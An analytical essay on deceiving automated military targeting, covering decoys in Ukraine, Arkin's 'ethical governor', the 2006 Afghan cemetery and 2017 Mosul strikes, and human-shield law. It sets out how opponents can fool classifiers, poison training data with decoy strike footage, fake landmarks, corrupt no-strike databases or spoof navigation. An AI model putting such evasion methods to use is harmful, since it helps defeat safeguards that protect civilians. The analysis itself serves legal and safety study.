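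Jet-powered models made up about 44% of the 6,421 drones that Russia launched in November, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). In one week late that month, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets but shot down or otherwise neutralised 91% of the other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got through.

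Because the mix has changed, the decoy shares from early 2026 may no longer hold, and the existing decoys are less useful. A radar lens can imitate the size of an armed drone but not the speed of a jet, so a slow foam decoy can only pass for a slow armed drone. Ukrainian crews can save their best interceptors for the jets unless Russia also builds fast decoys, which would cost more.

### Maurin's case for deceiving the whole chain

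Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, thinks armies should plan deception against software as well as commanders. Maurin would have them target "the entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision" and the speed at which it produces decisions. Units at every level, from section to corps, would coordinate their decoys, false signals and fake movements with the real ones. Maurin judges a deception by whether the enemy spends more on a decoy than the deceiver did, and whether the deceiver gains freedom to act.

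The argument starts from an episode on 5 January 2025, when a Ukrainian command post did not know who held a trench that its soldiers were due to occupy the next day. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench, because the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker to check the trench with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. The call had revealed that Russians held the position.

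But that call deceived people. Maurin admits that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and that not every targeting chain is automated. A new type of decoy, like a new paint scheme, may work only until developers retrain the software on it. Maurin also has a commercial interest in the idea as the founder of Fog Defence, which develops decoys that reproduce the electronic signatures of military units.

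Maurin says that, at worst, a decoy will take up some of the enemy's attention or computing capacity before the enemy rejects it. The dummy Kozerog suggests that a decoy can do worse and lead the enemy to the real launcher. But decoys might also do more damage to software than Maurin claims. If analysts mistake a dummy Patriot for a real one and add the strike video to their training data, the next version of the classifier will learn to classify painted wood as a Patriot, and the opponent will have poisoned the data without gaining access to it.

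### Where a decoy may stand

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine, lists decoys among the permitted ruses. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that every element of perfidy becomes unsettled when software does the classifying, but this hardly affects a dummy tank, because it doesn't imitate anything with legal protection.

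However, the treaty permits a ruse only if it breaks no other rule of the law of war, and placing a decoy in some locations can break one. In the example with 80 decoys, 48 drones blow up on worthless objects. This harms nobody if the decoys stand in empty fields, but if they stand in residential streets, the opponent has drawn 48 attacks into a neighbourhood that might otherwise have had none.

Article 58 of the protocol sets out the duties of the side that expects to be attacked. To the maximum extent feasible, each party must try to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect those civilians from the dangers of military operations. Lawyers call these measures "precautions against the effects of attack". They do not release the attacker from its own duties.

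The duty to take other precautions is broad enough to cover decoys, because a defender who uses them to draw fire is deliberately creating a danger. This duty applies even if, as one could argue, a rubber tank is not a military objective and the rule about densely populated areas therefore doesn't cover it. A defender who puts a dummy beside an apartment block because the enemy will find it believable there also comes close to using the residents as part of the deception.

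"Feasible" allows for military necessity, and a real Patriot may have to stand near the city it protects. A dummy intercepts nothing and needs no clear view of the sky, so its owner can usually choose the plausible site with the fewest people around it. This makes a dangerous site harder to excuse. The mock F-16 probably added little risk for civilians because it stood on an air base that was already a target. The mannequins are more worrying because they stand along roads, where a drone diving at one could hit a passing car.

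The attacker also has to account for decoys when judging proportionality. Suppose a commander accepts one expected civilian death for destroying a tank. If only 27% of the flagged tanks are real, one expected death per attack becomes 3.7 for every real tank destroyed. A commander who knows that most flagged tanks are probably fakes should therefore expect less military advantage from each attack. Software that makes this calculation by itself would need a current estimate of how many decoys are in the area, and the opponent can make that estimate wrong overnight by inflating a few more decoys.

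## The cemetery in Afghanistan: using a protected site as cover

A protected site can prevent an attack on a real target, even one that the attacker has identified correctly. In July 2006, an armed US Predator drone over southern Afghanistan filmed a large group of men standing in rows near a vehicle. US officers identified them as Taliban fighters and considered an attack, but held fire because the men were in a cemetery. Three years later, roboticists in the US state of Georgia used the episode to test software meant to keep autonomous weapons within the law.

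### What happened in July 2006

The incident became public in September 2006, when an NBC correspondent published a photograph from the drone. Reports differ on the size of the group, and nobody has publicly explained why. NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban* put it at about 190 people. The military acknowledged more than 100, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, and an AFP report in Space Daily, *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO*, gave about 100.

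Intelligence officers told NBC that they had been ready to fire, but that the rules of engagement prohibited attacks on cemeteries. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when it may use its weapons, and they are often stricter than the law. The official statement said that the group was in a cemetery, probably holding a funeral for Taliban killed nearby earlier that day, and that commanders had decided not to strike "at that specific location and time". CBS News pointed out that the statement gave no reason for the decision.

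Jack Jacobs, a retired US Army colonel, said on MSNBC that the rules generally barred attacks on religious sites, such as cemeteries and mosques, but not on religious gatherings. If so, the men were protected because they were in a cemetery, and the funeral made no difference. Commanders could waive the rules if a target was valuable enough. Two years earlier, US troops had fought through a huge cemetery at Najaf, in Iraq, against guerrillas who had filled its tunnels with weapons.

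The Taliban apparently went to the cemetery to bury their dead, and there is no evidence that they went there for protection. But any later group could learn from the news coverage that a cemetery might protect it. NBC News noted that the US military closely guards its rules of engagement because an enemy that learns them can change its tactics.

### How the ethical governor decides

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a project on robot ethics to the US Army in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to *Communications of the ACM*. One result was the "ethical governor", which Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes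 an attack and the hardware that executes it, and can block the attack or change how the weapon carries it out.

The governor first turns evidence into true-or-false statements. If a target's classification passes the mission's confidence threshold, the statement "target discriminated" becomes true, meaning that the system has identified the target. Other statements record whether the target is inside a permitted "kill zone" or near a hospital. The governor rebuilds the list of statements every time the weapon proposes an attack.

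The governor then checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the orders for the mission. The one that matters for the cemetery is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both parts are true, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. A single prohibition is enough, however valuable the target.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation to attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". It permits firing only if at least one order requires the attack.

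Finally, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm. It starts with the most effective weapon and considers every position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects positions that break a prohibition and estimates the civilian deaths and damage to buildings for the rest. If an attack from even the best position would do too much harm for the target's importance, it considers a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

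The whole decision can be written as

fire = *D* AND NOT (*F*₁ OR … OR *F*ₘ) AND (*O*₁ OR … OR *O*ₙ) AND *W*

*D* is true if the system has identified the target, each *F* is a prohibition, each *O* is an obligation, and *W* is true if the search finds an acceptable weapon and position. To prevent fire, an opponent only has to make *D* false or one *F* true. The opponent can try to make *D* false by painting stripes on a truck, or make an *F* true by moving it into a cemetery.

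### The cemetery run and the convoy run

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They had the drone's other software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could hold back an attack. They rated the targets 2 for military importance on a scale from 1 to 5, which allowed only a low level of civilian harm.

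In the cemetery run, the drone found enemy troops attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor worked through the decision as follows:

| Step | What the governor found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Identified target, in a kill zone, near a cultural landmark, a gathering of troops | All four statements true |
| Prohibitions | The cultural landmark rule applies | Attack blocked |
| Obligations | Not reached | None |
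| Weapon and position | Not reached | None |

The governor reported which prohibition had blocked the attack so that the drone's planning software or a human commander could consider an alternative. It did not estimate how many mourners a missile might kill, because the landmark rule had already prohibited the attack.

The convoy run tested the later steps. The drone found enemy vehicles with a hospital to the west, an apartment block to the north and an occupied taxi to the south. At first, the order to attack convoys applied and no prohibition did. The search rejected bomb positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment block, and selected one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

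The two runs protect sites in different ways. Enemy troops near a cultural landmark are safe from every weapon, but vehicles close to a hospital are safe only if the weapon would damage the hospital. An opponent who understood this would rather hide in a cemetery than beside a hospital. The hospital rule makes better use of the search because it depends on what the explosion would damage, while the cemetery rule depends only on where the target is.

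The results show that the program followed its rules in two prepared situations. The weapon data were invented, and the simulation supplied the correct identity of every target. The main loop printed in the 2009 paper lacks the line that stops an attack when the search fails, although the text describes that step. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) adds the missing line.

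### How an opponent can use the rule

An opponent can discover the cemetery rule without stealing the governor's code, by watching which targets the weapon passes over or by parking a few vehicles beside graves to see whether they are attacked. If the program applies the rule the same way every time, the opponent can rely on cemeteries for cover. A commander who is free to waive the rule is harder to predict. In 2006, US defence officials publicly refused to promise that they would always avoid religious sites, because militants often took cover in them.

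The amount of cover the rule provides depends on what counts as "near", and the 2009 paper gives no distance. Suppose that a district 10 kilometres square contains 20 well-separated cemeteries, each 50 metres in radius. If the weapon also avoids targets within 100 metres of their edges, the protected zones cover 1.4% of the district. With a margin of 500 metres, they cover 19%. A wide margin protects the graves from a badly aimed bomb, but it also lets an opponent shelter trucks and launchers in ordinary fields and houses nearby.

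The opponent might instead fake a landmark. If the software recognises cemeteries from the air, a few rows of stones could be enough. Checking every site against a map prevents this, but the map may not show graves dug since the war began. The deployer would then have to choose between trusting a camera that an opponent can fool and a map that may be out of date.

Corrupting the map itself would be harder but more dangerous. The US version is the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides its upkeep among several bodies. Regional commanders maintain the lists for their areas, while the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps data on religious, cultural and medical sites, among others. The lists are stored in one national database. An intruder could create a shelter by adding a false cemetery, or cause an attack on patients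 by deleting their hospital. Moving a cemetery's coordinates by 300 metres could expose the real graves and protect whatever stood at the false position.

Spoofing the drone's satellite navigation could have a similar effect without any intrusion, because the cemetery rule would then protect the wrong field.

Using a protected site as cover can itself be illegal. RASHID International, a heritage organisation, explains that the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property forbids any use of such property or its immediate surroundings that is likely to expose it to damage. A launcher parked just outside the wall of a historic cemetery could therefore break the rule, as could one parked among the graves. But the opponent's violation does not cancel the attacker's duties towards the site or the civilians there.

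### When a site loses its protection

The landmark rule combines two legal issues raised by the 2006 case, whether US forces could attack the men and whether they could attack the cemetery. The ICRC's casebook explains that fighters may be targeted directly, and entering a cemetery does not change that. A strike on the group could have been lawful if the identification was right, the expected harm to civilian mourners and the site was not excessive, and the attackers took the required precautions. The law did not require them to strike, and they had good moral and political reasons not to.

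A cemetery is ordinarily a civilian object, and some cemeteries also count as cultural property. Charlier and Mustafayev explain that cultural property is protected both by the general rules for civilian objects and by a special regime of its own. A civilian object becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A cemetery full of hidden ammunition could meet that test, but burying dead fighters in a cemetery would not make it a military objective.

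Hospitals have stronger protection. According to the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024), a hospital loses it only if someone uses the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function, and a warning has gone unheeded. States have accepted that such acts include storing weapons, running a command post and sheltering able-bodied fighters. Treating wounded fighters and posting armed guards do not count.

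The rules for the three kinds of site compare as follows:

| Site | When an attack on the site may be lawful | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civilian object, such as most cemeteries | It has become a military objective | Required if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit |
| Cultural property, under the Hague Convention and its Second Protocol | Its function has made it a military objective, and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | Required whenever circumstances permit |
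| Hospital | It has lost its special protection and is also a military objective | Always required, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate |

The warning gives fighters a chance to leave and staff a chance to move patients or answer a false accusation. If the fighters leave, or the attacker's information proves wrong, the attack may not go ahead.

An unheeded warning does not by itself permit an attack. The ICRC says that if the building does not meet the definition of a military objective, the attacker must use lesser measures, such as seizing it. If it does meet the definition, the attacker may strike only the building in use, or a separable part of it. The attacker must assume that patients and staff are still inside, and must count the later loss of medical care in the expected harm.

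The governor's prohibitions are therefore stricter than the law. Under the hospital rule in the 2009 paper, civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances be the object of attack". That wording comes from the Fourth Geneva Convention, but the constraints printed in the paper omit the convention's next article, which sets out how a hospital can lose its protection. The cemetery rule is stricter still, because it protects fighters who are merely near a site. A deployer may choose to be stricter than the law, but should recognise that doing so carries a military disadvantage.

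### Four remedies and the errors they invite

A deployer could handle fighters at a protected site in at least four ways:

| Remedy | What the weapon does | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute exclusion | Never fires at a target in the zone | Real targets escape, and opponents move into the zone |
| Coded exception | Fires if its data indicate that the site has lost protection | It attacks a site that is still protected |
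| Waiting | Holds fire until the fighters leave | It loses the target, or fires among civilians who are leaving too |
| Referral to a human | Asks a person to decide | The person approves a false report, or answers too late |

Absolute exclusion is the simplest option to program and test. The weapon needs an accurate position and map, but it doesn't have to judge what people are doing inside a building. The rule mainly hinders the deployer's military plans, although fighters who escape may also kill civilians later. Lt. Col. David Morrison of US Army intelligence complained about such an escape in 2006, telling NBC that the men at the cemetery "lived to fight another day".

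In theory, a coded exception follows the law more closely. Before allowing an attack on a hospital, the program would need to establish that fighters were using the building for harmful acts, that a warning had reached the right people, that the time limit had passed and that the misuse was continuing. It would also have to distinguish able-bodied fighters from wounded ones, usually while a roof hid them from the weapon's sensors.

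Even a fairly accurate program would wrongly flag many hospitals, because most hospitals don't shelter fighters. Suppose that 10 of 200 hospitals do, and that the program detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9 hospitals correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly. An opponent could cause more errors by leaving a dummy mortar in a hospital yard, hoping that the weapon's owner would take the blame for the attack. The ICRC finds that attackers can already easily claim a hospital was misused, and that the claim is difficult for others to refute. A warning would help only if someone could receive and judge the hospital's reply.

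Waiting fits the governor's design because the software rebuilds its evidence for each proposed attack. When the fighters walk out of the protected zone, the landmark statement becomes false. The official phrase "at that specific location and time" also left room for a later strike in 2006. But a munition that can circle for only one hour cannot wait through a two-hour funeral, and a large group may leave in many vehicles by different roads. The moment the fighters cross the boundary may also be the worst time to fire, since other mourners are probably leaving with them, so a new estimate of civilian harm is essential then.

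When a system refers a decision to a human, the human can consider facts that the programmers did not foresee. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, re-enacted the 2006 incident with a program that advises operators before a mission. The program showed the user the duty to fire on enemy targets and the ban on firing at those near cultural property. They also designed a way to override the governor during the mission. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, would have to approve firing against a prohibition, but one person could stop an attack. The operator would see an explanation of each prohibition and acknowledge it, and the system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

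If we read their design literally, an override reverses the governor's current setting instead of imposing a fixed one, which is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator sends an override to stop it. Before the command takes effect, the fighters step into the cemetery and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". The override would then reverse that setting and permit the attack. The requirement for two people could prevent this, but only if the software applied it based on the setting in force when the command took effect. Separate commands for "stop" and "fire" would be safer.

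Arkin and colleagues generally advised against overriding prohibitions and suggested that it might be wise to leave out the option, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". Leaving it out would prevent errors caused by an override, but the system could still fire wrongly because of errors in the evidence. If a hospital is missing from the map, for example, the governor has no basis for protecting it.

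The best default for an autonomous weapon is to exclude protected sites from attack and, if it can stay long enough, wait for the target to leave. Exceptions should be decided by people who have other intelligence and enough time to issue a warning and consider the reply. If an opponent jams the link, the weapon should continue to hold fire. The deployer will lose some targets this way, but it can lose fewer by basing the margin around each site on the weapon's actual blast, as the governor's search already does for hospitals. A coded exception would recover more targets, but it relies on the evidence that an opponent can most easily stage. It is harder to handle an opponent who uses civilians themselves as cover, because no map can show where they will be.

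### Arkin's case and the problem of identification

Arkin expects autonomous weapons to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. He adds that a robot feels no anger or wish for revenge, could quickly combine information from many sensors, and could report violations by the soldiers around it.

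Arkin supports the comparison with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These figures show that human judgement is a poor guarantee of lawful conduct, but not that a machine would do better, since no comparable figures exist for the governor in combat.

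*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and members of the public, in which 59% thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. But 56% found it unacceptable for such a robot to take human life in either open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a man in his 20s or 30s with a positive attitude towards robots, so neither figure is a reliable guide to public opinion.

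The main objection is that the governor relies on the weapon to identify correctly what is in view. Arkin and colleagues called accurate identification "a major assumption of this research", and in their 2012 paper they acknowledged that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but expected machines eventually to outperform people. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, as the drones over Ukraine's supply roads show. But recognising a type of truck is easier than telling a fighter from a mourner when both may wear the same clothes and stand in the same row.

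In 2010, a US air strike on three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killed as many as 23 civilians. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, recounts that the attackers believed the vehicles were carrying Taliban towards a US special forces team. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* says that two drivers aroused suspicion by flashing their headlights in the dark, and that the drone's crew later took praying as a sign that the travellers were Taliban.

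With that evidence, the governor would probably have approved the strike too, and the record would have shown that every check had passed. "Target discriminated" would have been true, no landmark was involved, and an order to attack enemy convoys would have applied. The search for the least harmful weapon would not have saved the passengers, because it would have counted them as fighters rather than civilians.

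In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 members of one family. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes a source who said that such incidents are "almost always an intelligence assessment problem" and never a problem of choosing the weapon. The governor's search improves the choice of weapon. People made both errors, which supports Arkin's doubts about human judgement, but a machine given the same false intelligence could repeat them.

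Arkin's group designed a partial remedy for use after a mistake. A second program compares the harm a strike caused with the harm the weapon had predicted, and adds the difference to a score that its designers call "guilt". As the score rises, the program disables the most destructive weapons first. In one simulated strike, two civilian deaths and a badly damaged building, none of them predicted, raised the score to 57.75 out of 100. A second identical strike would have disarmed the drone for the rest of its mission. This limits repeated errors but does not protect the first victims. It also gives the opponent another way to stop the weapon, by getting its operators to accept false reports of civilian deaths.

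The identification problem affects the cemetery rule less than the rest of the governor. If the drone in 2006 had misidentified ordinary mourners as Taliban, the rule would still have protected them.

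## Mosul, March 2017: civilians near a military target

Civilians move, so an attacker has to estimate how many are near a target at the moment of firing. One such estimate, in the Iraqi city of Mosul on 17 March 2017, was wrong by more than a hundred people. A US aircraft dropped one bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district to kill two Islamic State snipers, and at least 105 civilians died. People made all the decisions in this strike, but software that estimates civilian harm would depend on the same kinds of information.

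### The bomb and the house

The main official account is Isler's *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017), by the US Air Force general who investigated the strike. Iraqi counter-terrorism troops had held the same front line for three days, facing 35 to 40 Islamic State fighters. The fighters had driven families from their homes, planted bombs and knocked holes in the walls between houses to move unseen. The Iraqis attacked at about 7 a.m., and two snipers fired on them from a house. WEIS Radio's *US airstrike in Mosul caused explosion* puts the snipers on the roof, but Isler places them in the south-west corner of the second storey.

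Iraqi commanders asked for an air strike, and a US-led coalition headquarters in Erbil reviewed the request. Its staff considered intelligence on enemy activity, past reports of where civilians lived and the position of friendly troops. The officer in charge chose a GBU-38, a guided 500-pound bomb containing 87 kilograms of explosive, and expected it to affect only the second floor. The bomb hit at 8:24 a.m., and the whole house collapsed. Later engineering analysis indicated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16% to 20% of the building.

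Isler counted 101 civilians dead inside and four next door, and could not establish what had happened to another 36 people who may have been there. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, therefore gives a range of 105 to 141 deaths, and notes that rescuers reported at least 137 bodies. The Iraqi military first announced 61 deaths and blamed Islamic State. Some local claims exceed 500, but these may combine several attacks on the neighbourhood.

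### Why nobody counted the people inside

The house belonged to Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, a businessman who took in anyone who came. In the Associated Press's *Witnesses* (2017), a neighbour recalled warning him the evening before that it was unsafe to have so many people inside, and being told, "I can't turn people away."

Isler found that neither the Iraqi soldiers watching the house nor the coalition's surveillance had detected these people entering. A coalition spokesman told the Concord Monitor (2017) that bad weather had prevented aerial surveillance of the neighbourhood for the two days before the strike, and fog had prevented it on the day itself. The attackers therefore relied mainly on what soldiers could see from the ground.

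Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike could not have predicted the presence of civilians. This is easier to defend for the one house than for the district, where planners had reason to expect crowded houses even if they could not know which ones. Displaced families had been moving from house to house, and another neighbour was sheltering more than 100 people, the Associated Press found. A few days earlier and a few blocks away, a missile aimed at a car bomb had destroyed a nearby building and killed 27 people who had taken refuge there.

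Software could make the same mistake if it treated a building as empty because its sensors had detected nobody there. It would need to record how long the sensors had observed the building and how clear the view was. Otherwise, fog would lower its estimate of the number of civilians by making people harder to detect.

### The disputed explosives

Eleven days after the strike, the coalition's commander, Lt. Gen. Stephen Townsend, said it "sure looks like" the enemy had gathered the civilians in the house. Gibbons-Neff points out in *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul* that the investigation later contradicted this, finding that a neighbour had invited them in.

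Isler still attributed most of the deaths to Islamic State. He concluded that its fighters had stored explosives at the back of the second storey and that the bomb had set them off. He estimated their explosive weight at about 350 kilograms, more than four times that of the bomb. The bomb had entered at the front of the house, but the crater and the worst damage were at the back. Specialists also found traces of PETN and nitroglycerin, which did not match the bomb's filling.

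Residents rejected this account. Weeks before Isler's summary appeared, seven witnesses told the Associated Press that nobody had forced people into the house and that fighters had not rigged it with explosives. One of them, Khaled, had stayed there for two days and asked whether it was logical for him to live among explosives. One man had heard from a neighbour that a lone fighter fired a few rounds from the roof and ran. Rudaw reports that after the summary came out, residents still disputed the claims about snipers and a second explosion.

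Two snipers could have slipped in through a hole in the wall that morning without most of these witnesses knowing. Khaled had left the previous afternoon, and the next-door neighbour had last visited the previous evening. But it would have been hard to hide 350 kilograms of explosives in a small, crowded house. Ali Zanoun, one of the two people inside who survived, said the women stayed in the basement and the men on the two floors above. If so, men were living on the same floor as the supposed snipers and explosives, whereas Isler placed all the civilians below it.

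The crater is good evidence of a second explosion, but weaker evidence of who put the explosives there or why. Airwars says Iraqi and coalition officials had earlier considered whether a strike had ignited a fuel truck and perhaps a car bomb at the scene. The coalition also analysed the remains of its own strike, and the public has only a summary of the results.

It is even less certain that Islamic State planned a massacre. According to WEIS Radio, investigators believed that it had placed the snipers and explosives to draw a strike that would kill the people inside. In the Global Coalition's *Briefing with CJTF-Operation Inherent Resolve Spokesperson Col Ryan Dillon*, the spokesman said the group did this elsewhere in Mosul. But the residents' accounts in Isler's summary establish only that the fighters knew about the civilians. The fighters had warned the next-door neighbour to take his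 family away by the morning of 17 March, and said they would not be to blame for what happened if he didn't. They might have said this because they were preparing a trap, or only because they expected a battle. If they had wanted as many deaths as possible, they would have had little reason to tell anyone to leave.

### Showing civilians and hiding them

Townsend's suggestion and the theory of a trap describe opposite deceptions. Human shields protect a target only if the attacker knows about them and holds fire, whereas a trap depends on the attacker not knowing that civilians are there. The people in Abu Tawfiq's house could not have shielded the snipers, because nobody on the attacking side knew they were there.

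Using civilians as shields apparently worked elsewhere in western Mosul. On 5 March 2017, Islamic State fighters reportedly put members of seven families on the ground floor of a house and later moved them to the front line. Iraqi troops stopped firing when they saw the civilians, and rescued 48 of them the next day.

An opponent may show civilians in the hope of saving a particular target, or hide them in the hope that their deaths will restrain the deployer afterwards. After the outcry over al-Jadida, the coalition sharply reduced its flights over Mosul in April, according to Airwars data that Gibbons-Neff cites. Islamic State thus had a motive to arrange a massacre, but this does not prove that it did.

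### A weapon with a limit of ten deaths

Suppose that an autonomous weapon holds fire whenever it expects more than ten civilian deaths. It calculates

expected deaths = *n* × *p*

where *n* is the number of civilians it believes are in the building and *p* is each person's chance of dying. For an attack on two snipers with a small bomb, let *p* be 0.2. The figures are invented, but the last column of the table shows how far the weapon's estimate can be from the harm it would really cause.

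| Situation | Civilians counted | Civilians present | Deaths the weapon expects | Decision | Likely deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 5 | 5 | 1 | Fires | 1 |
| Opponent shows civilians | 60 | 60 | 12 | Holds fire | 0 |
| Opponent hides civilians | 5 | 120 | 1 | Fires | 24 |
| Opponent hides civilians and explosives | 5 | 120 | 1 | Fires | 108 |
| Opponent fakes civilians | 60 | 5 | 12 | Holds fire | 0 |

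Hidden explosives raise each person's real chance of dying to 0.9, but the weapon still uses 0.2. The opponent can therefore make either number in the formula wrong.

Changing the limit does not solve the problem. An opponent needs 51 visible civilians to stop the attack when the limit is ten expected deaths, but only 26 when it is five. The lower limit does not protect the hidden civilians, because the weapon calculates only one expected death and still fires. A limit below one would save them, but the weapon would then be of little use in a city.

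### Why proportionality is not a number

A fixed limit on deaths does not account for the military advantage of the particular attack, which is the other half of proportionality. Nine deaths would probably be excessive for one sniper whom troops could easily avoid, while eleven might not be excessive for a launcher about to fire on a crowded city. A deployer could set a separate limit for each type of target, but the advantage also varies within a type. Isler justified the al-Jadida strike by the casualties that the snipers would have inflicted on the advancing Iraqis. Killing the same two men would have brought less advantage the day before, when the advance had not begun.

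An average can also conceal a small chance of disaster. Suppose that the weapon's software allows for displaced families. It assigns a 95% chance that the house holds five people, with one expected death, and a 5% chance that it holds 120 people and a store of explosives, with 108. The total is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 108 = 6.35

The weapon fires even though it has calculated a one-in-twenty chance of killing about a hundred people. A careful commander who saw the two possibilities separately would probably look for another way to find out who was inside.

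An attacker who stays below the limit must still take precautions. If a smaller munition would stop the snipers just as well and kill nobody, the attacker should use it, even if the larger one would kill only nine people. Proportionality also covers injuries and damage to homes, which a count of deaths leaves out. The al-Jadida bomb was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements in support of the Iraqi troops that day. With a limit of ten deaths for each engagement, the coalition could have expected 810 civilian deaths without exceeding the limit in any of them.

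US forces have used such numbers, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. A commander who expected more deaths than the cut-off had to ask a superior for approval. Critics feared that staff would come to regard any smaller number as acceptable, although the cut-off did not define what the law permitted. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

A limit still has some value for an autonomous weapon because engineers can test it, every weapon will apply it the same way, and it can stop some of the worst attacks. But an estimate below ten should not count as permission to fire, and the weapon should also hold fire when it has too little information to make an estimate.

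### The law on human shields

Human shielding means using legally protected people to deter attacks on fighters or military objectives. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids a party to use the presence or movements of civilians, or to direct their movements, to make a place immune from military operations. The protocol covers wars between states, so it did not apply directly to the fight against Islamic State. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the ban customary law in every armed conflict.

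Whether a party has broken the ban on using human shields depends on its purpose. A sniper who picks an inhabited house for its view endangers the residents and may break other rules, but is not necessarily using them as shields. If Islamic State hid the people in al-Jadida to get them killed, it may itself have been attacking them, by Kwik's reasoning about the marked bags at a market.

Under Article 51(8), a side keeps all its duties towards civilians when its opponent uses shields. Kwik writes that an attacker may not go ahead with a disproportionate attack by "transferring" responsibility for the extra deaths to the side that used the shields. But lawyers disagree about how much shields should count when the attacker estimates whether the harm would be excessive.

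The usual view is that people forced to act as shields count fully as civilians when judging whether an attack is proportionate, because they have done nothing to lose their protection. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein argued for some allowance in the attacker's favour, fearing that the side that broke the law would otherwise benefit from its violation. The main objection is that such an allowance penalises the hostages for what their captors did. Under the Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual, harm to human shields would not make an attack disproportionate, but a revision in December 2016, three months before al-Jadida, removed that exclusion.

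Willing shields are more controversial. Some lawyers argue that people who choose to protect a military target are taking a direct part in the fighting, so an attacker need not count them. In guidance published in 2009, the Red Cross distinguishes between physical and legal obstacles. Someone who blocks the path of advancing infantry may be taking a direct part, but a person standing on a roof to prevent an air strike does not physically stop the bomb. That person relies on the attacker's respect for the law, remains a civilian and counts in the assessment.

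Whoever deploys the weapon would have to settle this dispute in its software. With 60 people around the snipers, the weapon in the example calculates 12 expected deaths if it counts everyone in full, and holds fire. If it counts each person as half, it calculates six expected deaths and fires. If it leaves out human shields, it calculates none.

A camera cannot show why people are standing on a roof. They may have volunteered, or someone out of view may be threatening their families. Children cannot meaningfully volunteer. A weapon should therefore count everyone there fully as a civilian and, as with protected sites, leave any exception for a human to decide.

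### Civilians who exist only in the software

An opponent might be able to stop the weapon without endangering anyone, by making it register dozens of civilians on an empty roof. Kwik asks whether this would be human shielding. His first instinct is that it would not, because the ban exists to keep real civilians out of danger. He compares it to spreading a false story, which the attacker believes without checking, that dozens of civilians live in the empty rooms beside an arms depot. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

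Kwik's answer is convincing for a single attack. When the opponent in the table fakes 60 civilians, the snipers escape and nobody dies. But later attacks could endanger real civilians if the deployer discovers the trick and stops trusting the weapon's counts. Suppose the deployer halves every count. The weapon then treats a real crowd of 60 as 30, calculates six expected deaths, and fires. The opponent's deception has put real civilians at risk, even though the opponent never moved anyone.

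Deceiving the software with printed patterns would be difficult, because it would have to detect many separate people and keep detecting them as the weapon moved. Heated dummies behind windows might be cheaper and more reliable.

An opponent could also use covers or altered data to make the software overlook people who are really there. Kwik's argument would not excuse this, because the civilians would be in real danger.

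### The school in Minab

An attacker can also miscount civilians without any deception. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has opened an investigation, and its preliminary findings reportedly suggest that US forces carried out the strike.

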